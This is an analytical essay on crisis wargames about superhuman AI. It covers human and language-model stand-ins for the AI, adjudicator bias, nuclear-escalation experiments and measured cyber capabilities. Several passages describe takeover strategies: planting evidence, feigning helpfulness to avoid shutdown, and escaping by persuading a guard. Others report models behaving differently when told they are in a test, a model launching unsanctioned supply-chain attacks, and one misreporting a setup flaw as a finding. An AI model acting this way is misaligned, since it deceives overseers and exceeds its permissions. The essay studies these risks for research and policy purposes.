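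This finding also suggests an obvious move for a hostile AI: planting evidence against China to keep the two governments from cooperating while the AI spread. The exercise had no player to make that move. In the second turn, the AI agents had no known motives and did not communicate, and the officials said they needed to understand the AI's psychology before trying to talk to it. A real AI might contact them first to make an offer, threaten them or lie to them.

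### How much the adjudicator decides

In a game about a conventional battle, the adjudicator can use physics and records of past fighting to work out the possible outcomes, then roll dice to choose one. Downes-Martin points out that a novel crisis offers no such records. The adjudicator must decide what could happen, then what did happen, and finally what each side learns about it. Adjudicators do this with no better understanding of the situation than the players have, which is why he calls them the dominant players. He also asks why their expert advisers, if they do know more, aren't the ones playing.

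Epstein has measured how much the choice of adjudicator can affect outcomes. A panel of four AI judges ruled on the 378 scripted actions described earlier, and Epstein compared the results with those from the rulebook. The panel changed 40 outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successes moved by only eight. Comparing only the success rates would have missed most of the changes. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed under most of the AI adjudicators and in every repeat run.

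Those rulings came from AI judges in a scripted exercise. The best-known case of human controllers overruling a surprise move is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. It tested new ways of fighting an unnamed enemy in a scenario set in 2007. Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side of 90 people against an American team of 350.

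*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs what happened from interviews and official records. The American side issued an ultimatum, so Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. He launched missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying planes that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes.

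General Buck Kernan, who headed the command running the exercise, ordered the controllers to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing and were available for only 36 hours. The controllers later forbade Van Riper to shoot at the transport aircraft and told him to place his air defences in the open, where the Americans could easily destroy them. When he complained, Kernan replied, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper gave up command after six days.

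His own account is in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a memo kept secret until 2024. According to the memo, the controllers worked backwards from the number of ships the American side needed to continue, and counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They also refused to let him use chemical weapons because this did not fit his character's "persona", although the planners had written that persona as willing to use them if American troops invaded.

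Another episode in the memo is closer to what might happen in a game about superhuman AI. Van Riper knew that the Americans could intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive ones by courier, and his airfields signalled to planes with lights. But the controllers assumed that once the Americans had destroyed his communication centres, his forces would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which the Americans could tap. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how his system worked.

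U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts so far. According to Zenko, the report also acknowledges that the controllers restricted the enemy until "the end state was scripted". The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports a judgement that Van Riper's findings foreshadowed the difficulties American forces faced in Iraq.

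Van Riper's ideas were simple enough to explain in a briefing, yet the controllers overrode some of them and misjudged others. A superhuman AI's best move might be much harder to explain. However, Kernan was protecting an expensive schedule and a set of military concepts, while many organisers of AI crisis games want to explore how dangerous AI could be, so their adjudicators may be more tempted to let the AI win.

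### Errors that make the AI look too weak

The most obvious error is that the human playing the AI misses strategies. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, distinguishes games that explore how experts would use a new capability from games that show how novices would "flail around with" it. When the capability is superhuman intelligence, every human player is a novice and may not realize it. In one game about new military concepts, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more of them.

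Nobody has measured how much the missed strategies matter in a crisis game, and a fair comparison of two stand-ins for the AI would take too many games. Keren's chess experiment shows that missing a single decisive move can seriously hurt a player's result, but its scores can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a crisis game.

Human speed is another source of error. If one of Adler's half-hour rounds covers three months, an AI working day and night has 2,160 hours, or 4,320 times as long as the stand-in. Part of this effect cancels out because the officials' players also have only half an hour. But a real AI could read every document and rehearse every conversation while the officials slept, and the game omits this advantage because both sides think at the same speed. It is unknown how much the extra time affects who wins, and Jones's results in Hex suggest that extra thinking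 eventually stops helping.

One person also has to play many copies of the AI. In the game that China tried to stop, the organisers modelled thousands or millions of AI factions, but an organiser estimated that the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of computing power, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs made up 20 per cent of all AIs at first and more than half at one point. On those figures, a few factions can reasonably represent the AIs' different goals.

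Limits on actions per turn are a much worse simplification for AIs than for human leaders. *Intelligence Rising* limits each team to two policy actions per turn, to represent leaders' limited attention. Under that rule, an AI team would also get two actions, even if the AI it represented had a million copies that could each hold a different conversation. Organisers could allow the team more actions, but the human players would still have to think of them. No published comparison shows how much this changes the result.

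### Errors that make the AI look too strong

Adjudicators can let the AI's actions succeed too easily. In one AI game in Berkeley with about 40 players, a team of three played the AI. The rules did not limit what a team could do in a turn, so players could declare that they had launched a cyberattack or released a new model, and the only check was the game master's judgement. Some players were not sure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals using a powerful model.

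In the game that the AIs won easily, they could take over through persuasion well before they were superhuman at it. By then everyone important needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited every conflict between their human clients. The participant who described the game doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as in these exercises. This doubt is reasonable because the human playing the AI has to convince only the adjudicator.

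The size of this error is also unknown for AI, but military games show that it can be serious for technology that doesn't exist yet. In an exercise the year before Millennium Challenge, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, though the American commander had never known where they were. According to Zenko, the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. In Millennium Challenge itself, the American side fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned, even if the first deliveries had come a year early. Adjudicators have no record of breakdowns to consult for future technology or for superhuman AI.

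The designers of *Intelligence Rising* made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players take fast progress seriously. A few years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this faster pace had been surprisingly close to reality.

When one person plays every copy of an AI, the copies may also coordinate better than real ones would. They never misunderstand or betray each other unless the player decides they should, as some players do. In the game that China tried to stop, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, and the AIs that refused to build successors were worried about this kind of betrayal. These examples show that organisers can reduce the error, but not how large it is when they don't.

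Millennium Challenge handled this problem well by dividing the enemy between two players. Van Riper commanded its forces, and an ambassador played its government. Each hid his plans from the other, and Van Riper did not confirm that the ambassador had misled him until he read the ambassador's notes after the exercise. Organisers of an AI game could likewise divide the AI between several players with different goals and let them communicate only through the adjudicator. However, this might make the AI too weak, since real copies of an AI could be far better at cooperating than a group of strangers.

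Finally, the officials in the game may lack AI tools that they would have in reality. RAND set its scenario 12 to 18 months in the future but told players to assume that technology had not changed significantly and that today's weaknesses remained. In all four runs, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences. If such defences exist by then, the exercise makes the attack look harder to stop than it would be.

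RAND has suggested a way to measure how much the missing tools matter. Future runs may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may give them better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give at least a rough estimate. But AI tools would not always help the officials, because a hostile AI might be advising them, as it was in the game that the AIs won by persuasion.

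A game can be inaccurate even when errors in opposite directions cancel out and produce the right result. Suppose the human playing the AI misses a software flaw that would have let the AI escape, and the adjudicator then wrongly lets the AI escape by persuading a guard. The game correctly ends with the AI free, but the officials respond by training their guards and don't fix the flaw.

### When a plausible opponent is enough

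Organisers who run games to train decision-makers, or to make them question their assumptions, can reply that they need only a plausible opponent. Millennium Challenge supports this reply. B. B. Bell, the general who lost the fleet, called it a disaster from which everyone learned a great lesson. He later directed the creation of at least 20 red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in their own side's plans by thinking like the enemy. To learn the lesson, he needed only an opponent with one good idea that he hadn't considered, and he still valued it after the controllers refloated his ships.

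Downes-Martin distinguishes games meant to show what an enemy intends from games meant to show how the organisers' own side copes with the enemy's capabilities. In the first kind, the people playing the enemy have to think as it does. In the second, they can ignore its culture and habits and be as dangerous as its capabilities allow, so a person playing an AI wouldn't have to resemble one. But while a person can use an enemy's missiles to their full range, using a superhuman intelligence to its full extent would mean finding the plans it would find, which a person can't do.

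The reply therefore holds for games used to practise making decisions or to find some of the questions that officials can't yet answer, but not for games used to judge whether a defence is good enough. Downes-Martin argues that a wargame can provide evidence against a plan but not for it, because each game follows one path out of an enormous number. A weak player standing in for the AI makes this worse, because nobody in the room may be able to find the paths that would defeat the plan.

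Training also changes what people believe about the world. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* say that players can change their minds a great deal, and that running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a military conflict over AI. Their worry may be justified, but they wrote the rules and made the rulings, so some of what they learned from the games came from their own assumptions. An official who plays once is less likely to notice this. If officials leave a training game with a new view of how dangerous AI is, the game has served as a forecast, whether or not its organisers intended it to.

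## Experiments with language models as wargame players

In most published wargame experiments with language models, the models play governments, national leaders or officials, not a superhuman AI. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes using Snow Globe to simulate a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, but that exercise simulated the response to the incident, which is a different task from playing the AI that caused it.

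These experiments can show whether a model keeps to its role and how much the rules, the instructions and its training affect its play, but not how closely it would match a superintelligence. Anyone who casts a model as the AI in a crisis game will face the same problems.

### Ability and conduct

A language model can be a poor stand-in for the target system because it can't find the moves that system would find, which is the problem Vinge's principle describes. Even when it could find the right move, its training may lead it to refuse, choose something milder, or play every character in the same reasonable way.

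*Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models fight each other with incomplete information, clearly shows that some models lack the ability to carry out a winning strategy. One way to win is to advance tanks under the protection of surface-to-air missiles while keeping track of lines of sight. This takes several coordinated steps. Only three of the models managed it, and nothing suggests that the others avoided it by choice.

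By contrast, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests conduct almost entirely. A model advises a state called Alpha and recommends a level of pressure on its rival Beta, from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). According to the prompt, a launch eliminates Beta, wins the game immediately and brings no retaliation, and Alpha's leaders expect to win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. In one version Alpha controls 10 per cent of the resources and Beta 55 per cent, so Alpha can win only by launching. A model needs no strategic talent to find this move, because the move is in the instructions, so if it recommends something else, the reason is probably its conduct.

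The prompt presents all this as an academic game theory simulation. The researchers also tested it in Japanese, French and Portuguese, and their paper's title continues, "Try Asking It in Japanese". A model's recommendations can therefore depend on how someone asks.

Organisers can run a similar test on the model that plays the AI in their own game. If it plays weakly, they can give it a strong plan to carry out. If it does this well, it probably played weakly because it lacked a good plan. If it weakens the plan, a more intelligent model with the same training might do so too.

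A language model's restraint makes it a worse stand-in for a future AI only if that AI would not show the same restraint. The future AI may have had similar training, in which case a well-behaved model could portray it accurately. But many crisis games assume that this training has failed, so a model whose training succeeded has to portray an AI without that restraint.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

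In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only a verbal description of each. Occasionally an accident replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

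| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% |

The win and loss counts exclude games in which a model played against itself. In 95 per cent of all games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

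GPT-5.2's record reversed when there was a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all four of its games without one would be among its six losses is:

(6/12) × (5/11) × (4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 0.03

This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the deadline may not be the cause either. Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from those without.

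The other models were unprepared for the change. In one 12-turn game, Claude had a lead of 3.98 after a long advance, and a lead of 5 would have won outright. It noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's usual restraint, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

Claude had learned GPT-5.2's habits and lost when they changed. GPT-5.2 was not generally the stronger player, since each model won three games against the other. A language model that plays the AI in a crisis game could change in the same way. Organisers who test a model in a calm scenario may get a very different opponent in the last round, when the AI is about to lose.

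Payne credits the models with perceptive judgements of each other, but some of these came from their briefings. GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, with "dangerously high risk tolerance". The briefing for one side had already described the opposing leader in both these ways. Claude's remarks about GPT-5.2's broken threats are better evidence of insight, because Claude could only have learned of those threats from the play.

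### What escalation measures

A model that wins Payne's game by repeatedly escalating is not necessarily a dangerous strategist. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. An all-out nuclear strike led to mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a one-sided strike could win. A crude program that always chose one of the most extreme actions available might do well against a cautious opponent without understanding the crisis.

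Escalation did not guarantee victory. Gemini, the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, lost eight of its 12 games against the others. But the results still reflect both strategic skill and willingness to do what the rules reward. In one game, GPT-5.2's stated aim was to regain territory without sliding into nuclear war. It lost under the game's rules, but a real government that lost some ground and avoided nuclear war might be fairly satisfied.

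League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got much calmer results from their own game. Their models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. At first both sides set their own aims, and they avoided war but held nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons.

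Changing one instruction therefore had a larger effect than changing the weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They contrast this with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's explanation in War on the Rocks that models learn from texts containing a lot about coercion and deterrence and little about de-escalation. Both could be partly right, since a model may have learned from such texts what a state with an aggressive goal is supposed to do.

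League and Dawson ran each case only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: they set no goals at first, and they let the models describe moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They don't know which difference mattered.

A game's rules can also lead researchers to misread its results. *Age of LLM* first interpreted some of its results as a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that interpretation after concluding that the effect came largely from the game's rules, which resolved missile launches in secret.

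In a crisis game about superhuman AI, the stand-in's aggression could likewise come mainly from the goal in its instructions. If organisers tell a model to take control at any cost, it may attack in the first round, which would look frightening but might be poor play. A superhuman AI with the same goal might spend months being helpful, because an early attack would give officials a reason to switch it off while they still could. A stand-in can therefore be more aggressive than the system it represents but much less dangerous.

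### A model plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered roughly 24 hours.

The instructions set how much weight the model should give to Russia's priorities and institutions. They also included a penalty for escalation, which combined the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

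The model was a capable opponent in several respects. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and sent deniable underwater missions to discourage another attempt. The response split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. In another turn, the model made up a plausible legal basis for the Russian presence, and the attachés had to debate how to answer it.

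The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent but too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or contacted another head of state directly to apply pressure. It also never overreacted, though the experts thought Russia's real leaders sometimes would. It increased the pressure in steady steps that sometimes seemed unrelated to what NATO did.

The institute suggests two causes. The penalty for escalation encouraged caution, and off-the-shelf models tend to produce rational, consensus-style answers because of the text they learn from. Organisers can correct the penalty, which was a mistake in the instructions, but the models may still behave this way afterwards. One game isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

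Some of the model's moves also lacked a purpose. For example, it proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the UN, which didn't seem to serve any Russian goal. This looks more like a lack of ability, though the institute thinks a clear objective at the start would help. In League and Dawson's game, however, giving one side a clear objective set off the nuclear exchange.

The results can't show whether the model played Russia better or worse than people would have, because there was no comparison game with a human team in that role. Still, the experts knew a lot about how Russia behaves and could say what was missing. Nobody could do the same for a model playing a superhuman AI. If it played calmly and methodically, some observers would find this convincing and others naive, and neither group would have a real case to compare it with.

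### Habits from training

Older evidence suggests that training affects how models behave in crises. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a 2024 wargame simulation in which all five language models tested escalated in some way. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. This fits the idea that such training makes models more restrained, but a single model could have been unusual for other reasons.

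Payne suggests the same explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint. Even its most extreme plans were designed to spare cities and limit attacks to military targets. He can't confirm the explanation from outside OpenAI, and he notes that other differences between the models could also account for the pattern. If he is right, training raised the amount of pressure needed to make GPT-5.2 escalate but did not make escalation impossible.

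Models may also play differently when they think they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that every model in the study became less warlike when told it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish deception. A model might take the mention of a test as a hint about what kind of answer people want.

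A crisis game in which an AI escapes its developers' control looks a lot like an alignment test, even if nobody calls it one. A model that recognises the resemblance may, for whatever reason, give the officials a gentler opponent to practise against than it would in another setting.

Language models also tend to play different characters alike. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, with language models that simulated such teams in a fictional crisis between the US and China. Giving some simulated players extreme traits, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to the results. When the models wrote out discussions within a team, the members agreed with each other to a farcical degree.

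These were early models, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. But if a model ignores the character it is assigned, rolling dice for the AI's values, as in Adler's game, makes little sense. The organisers would think they had explored a hostile AI, a cautious one and a loyal one, when the model had behaved the same way in all three games.

Payne's newer models used their characters' descriptions in their reasoning. When Claude played the more volatile leader, for example, it wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability. But each model played both leaders during the tournament and kept its distinctive style with both, so the models seem to have learned to talk in character more thoroughly than to act in character.

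### Why a more capable model may not be a better stand-in

A more capable model should narrow the gap in ability. It can find plans that an older model misses and coordinate more steps, and it may outplay the people whose games it learned from.

Better understanding does not necessarily improve a model's play. GPT-5.2 often identified why it was losing. In one game it identified that Claude probably took its restraint for weakness, but stayed restrained. A more intelligent model with similar training might describe this problem more accurately and still show the same restraint.

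A model's conduct as the adversary could even get worse as its ability improves. A more capable model may be quicker to notice that a scenario is a test, or that a fictional plan for disabling a power grid would also work on a real one. Its developer also has a good reason to train it to refuse requests for attack plans, since the skill that makes its plans more useful to the organisers also makes them more dangerous than an older model's.

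However, a capable model might also better understand that it is playing a part and stick to it more closely. None of these experiments separates this effect from the others, so organisers can't assume that switching models will change conduct in either direction.

This makes results from different models hard to compare. Suppose the AI wins 60 per cent of games when one model plays it and 40 per cent when a newer model does. The newer model may be a weaker planner, or a better planner that is less willing to hurt the officials. Someone who looked only at the win rates might conclude that AI had become less of a threat. Giving both models the same strong plan and comparing how they carry it out would help show which explanation is right.

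### Thousands of cheap games

The best argument for language models as players is that they can play many games. Payne argues that thousands of games could explore crises for which history offers few examples, provided researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people. League and Dawson add that even a well-funded programme could not run enough games with people to account for the backgrounds and moods they bring to a game.

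With 30 games each, chance alone typically makes two stand-ins' average scores differ by about 0.12, but with 1,000 games each, the difference falls to about 0.02.

Researchers could also use repeated games to find out why League and Dawson's results differ from Payne's. They could run four versions of one scenario, with or without an assigned goal, and with either a list of moves or free choice. Playing each version 100 times would take 1,600 hours with people in four-hour sessions, but models could play many of the games at the same time.

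Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played the same crises in recognisably different ways, so an organiser could add some variety by having each of them play the AI in turn. Snow Globe can also add unexpected events during the game, according to Brennan and colleagues.

Among a thousand different people, someone might think of an attack that a language model would miss in all thousand of its games. The model's results would then be very precise, but only for crises in which the AI doesn't use that attack.

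Critics also doubt that models can replace people in wargames. Panda and Reddie argue that games played entirely by language models provide data about language models, not about human behaviour. In their view, treating wargaming as a search for the best strategy is a category error, because a wargame is a way to study how people think under strategic conditions. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, thinks that even a model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

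These objections are strong when models play presidents and generals, but much weaker when a model plays the AI. The AI being simulated will probably be a related system, so data about language models is closer to what the organisers want. A sensible arrangement would be for people to play the officials and a model to play the AI, much as the National Security Institute did with Russia.

This gives up most of the advantage of games that are easy to run, because every session again needs a room full of people. Organisers could instead run thousands of games among models, pick out the few in which the AI did something interesting, and have people play from those positions. They would still need to recognise which games were interesting, and the officials played by models might have fallen for tricks that no person would.

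### Five failure modes and a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, considers language models dangerous in open-ended wargames for the same reason that they are convenient. A model can play the actors and also rule on what happens, so its words determine both what an actor tries and what becomes true in the game. Matlin names five ways in which this can fail. They can be read as follows, with examples from other experiments:

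- **Decision laundering:** an assumption goes into the game and comes out looking like a finding. If organisers tell Red to get its way and then report that Red is aggressive, they have learned little about Red.
- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. Epstein's AI judges sometimes reversed an outcome when they ruled on the same action again, and a player who sees only one ruling would never know.
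- **Role collapse:** the model stops playing its character and falls back on its own habits, as when a pacifist and a sociopath make the same decisions.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** the rulings drive the conflict upwards, whatever the players intended. Payne's fixed rule about territory has a similar effect, and a model that adjudicates freely could do the same thing less visibly.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the game leaves out important strategies because no player thinks of them.

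The last of these problems, the shortfall of ability, is the hardest to notice. Organisers can detect unstable rulings by repeating them and role collapse by changing the character, but a strategy that nobody thought of does not appear in the record. A transcript may be long, coherent and full of intelligent reasoning, as Payne's 780,000 words were, and still omit the move that would have decided the crisis.

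Using one model as both player and adjudicator makes this worse, because a model that lacks the knowledge to attempt an attack may also reject that attack when a human player proposes it. Organisers can reduce this risk by using an unrelated model or an expert as adjudicator, though either may lack the same knowledge.

Matlin concludes that no wargame with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to checking by outsiders, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks would not be enough. Until then, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the models that influence decisions, because a game can expose a model's failures even if it doesn't prove the model is safe to rely on.

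The organisers of a wargame about superhuman AI could show that their rulings are stable and that their stand-in for the AI follows its instructions. But they could not show that the stand-in leaves out nothing important, because that would require comparing it with the target system or something equally strong.

The demand is reasonable when someone uses a game as evidence that a defence works. It seems too strict when a game reveals a gap in the defence, because engineers can check the gap on the real system. Games with human players also have blind spots, and governments have long relied on such games without an auditable case. That may be a reason to hold those games to a higher standard too.

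## What measured gains in AI ability show about outdated stand-ins

Researchers can't compare a stand-in with a target system that doesn't exist yet, but they can give an older model and its successor the same test. If they treat the older model as the stand-in and its successor as the target system, the difference in results shows how far a crisis game in the summer of 2026 would have misrepresented the AI of that autumn.

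### From no successes to no failures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest network so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

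Earlier AISI networks contained a planted weakness for the models to find, but this network did not. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on it and worked with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 of its runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

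The test conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result therefore doesn't show that someone could use the public version to break into a real company. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that all three models ran without these safeguards, so the safeguards can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

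Suppose officials in a summer crisis game had to decide whether a network like this would keep out a hostile AI, played by GPT-5.6 Sol. The network would probably have kept it out every time, and the officials could reasonably have concluded that the network was safe enough. If GPT-6 Astra had played the AI a few months later, they would have concluded the opposite.

A moderate gain in ability could have this effect, because an attack on a network takes many steps and one failure can end it. AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average but finished in only three of ten attempts. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes the attack about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent if the chance at each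 step is 99 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because a model may get stuck at the same point in every attempt. Still, a stand-in that is only slightly less reliable than the target system at each step may almost never complete a long attack in front of the officials.

Models with the same success rate can also differ in speed. Both Astra models always got in, but Constantin gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The National Security Institute's game about Svalbard covered roughly 24 hours. In that time, the newer model would usually finish its attack and the older one usually would not.

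### How quickly a stand-in goes out of date

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. ARC Prize also verified a 100 per cent score for the same model on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. So a stand-in's strength depends on both the model's age and the software organisers put around the model.

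Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play a fairly obscure wilderness board game ten times, taking notes as they go and trying to score well in the last two rounds. In the first experiments, run in July, the models hardly improved with practice and stayed well below expert players. GPT-6 Astra later scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best.

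Part of its success came from a single card that let players bypass much of the game's strategy, such as managing fatigue and planning efficient routes. Earlier models had used the card too, but not to its full effect. Epoch AI later banned the card to measure learning rather than whether a model could find one trick. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models.

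Anyone who had watched only those models play would have had no reason to think the card was important. It was in plain view and the models knew the rules, so the record of their games would have looked complete. But the best of the human players Epoch AI recruited had also exploited the card, so a good human player would have been a better stand-in for GPT-6 Astra here than the older models.

A model's conduct can change from one version to the next, as well as its ability. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or suppliers it relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. An organiser who used an earlier model as a stand-in would have underestimated how often the newer one would try this without permission.

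Organisers can't always solve the problem by using the newest model. The public versions have safeguards that may stop them from planning a cyberattack, even in a game. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, avoids some of these restrictions but is less capable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model in October six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Its score fell between those of models released in March and April. A crisis game that used it as the AI in October would therefore have shown roughly the cyber ability that leading models had in the spring, when the best AISI result was three successes in ten on the easier network.

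### Strong in one round and weak in the next

Fast progress on one test doesn't make a model good at everything a stand-in has to do. In the spring, leading models could hardly beat Slay the Spire, a video game that rewards long-term strategy, but by October they won more than 90 per cent of their runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent at that level but only 17 per cent at the hardest, where Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85 per cent.

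Epoch AI, the research group behind these game tests, also gives models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

These weaknesses are serious because a stand-in's hardest job is to think of plans that nobody else in the room has considered. A model might be able to break into the power company's network but then use its access predictably. The officials would see a frightening attack followed by a mediocre campaign, and might wrongly conclude that getting through the first day is the hard part.

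The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a team of people and models plays the part of the AI, a model that chooses between plans may therefore pick its own over a person's stronger one.

In an earlier round of the same test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a model with this weakness were asked to analyse a thousand crisis games after they were played, it could likewise present a flaw in the setup as a discovery about AI.

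General scores don't show where a model is weak. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's overall index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on the work tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar split between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Organisers should therefore test a prospective stand-in on the kinds of action their scenario needs.

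The target system may also be uneven in ability, and if it had the same weak spots as a current model, the current model would portray those parts of its behaviour quite well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers some tentative evidence, from a small sample, that one weakness is persistent. But weak spots can disappear quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. An organiser who sets a game a year in the future can't know which of today's weaknesses will remain.

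### Replacing guesses with measured success rates

Adjudicators influence a crisis game so much that better odds for even a few actions would be valuable. Cyberattacks are the best place to start, because testers have measured how often models succeed at them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for security challenges at four levels of difficulty, using real software and hardware. An adjudicator could turn them into rolls of a 20-sided die, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent:

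| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Roll needed | GPT-6 Astra | Roll needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 18 or higher | 63% | 8 or higher |
| Medium | 15% | 18 or higher | 30% | 15 or higher |
| Hard | 17% | 18 or higher | 39% | 13 or higher |
| Elite | 0% | none | 0% | none |

The adjudicator still has to decide how hard the proposed attack is. But two adjudicators who agree on the difficulty will now use the same odds, and others can check where the number came from. Epstein's AI judges also changed far fewer outcomes on a second ruling when they started from a number in the rulebook.

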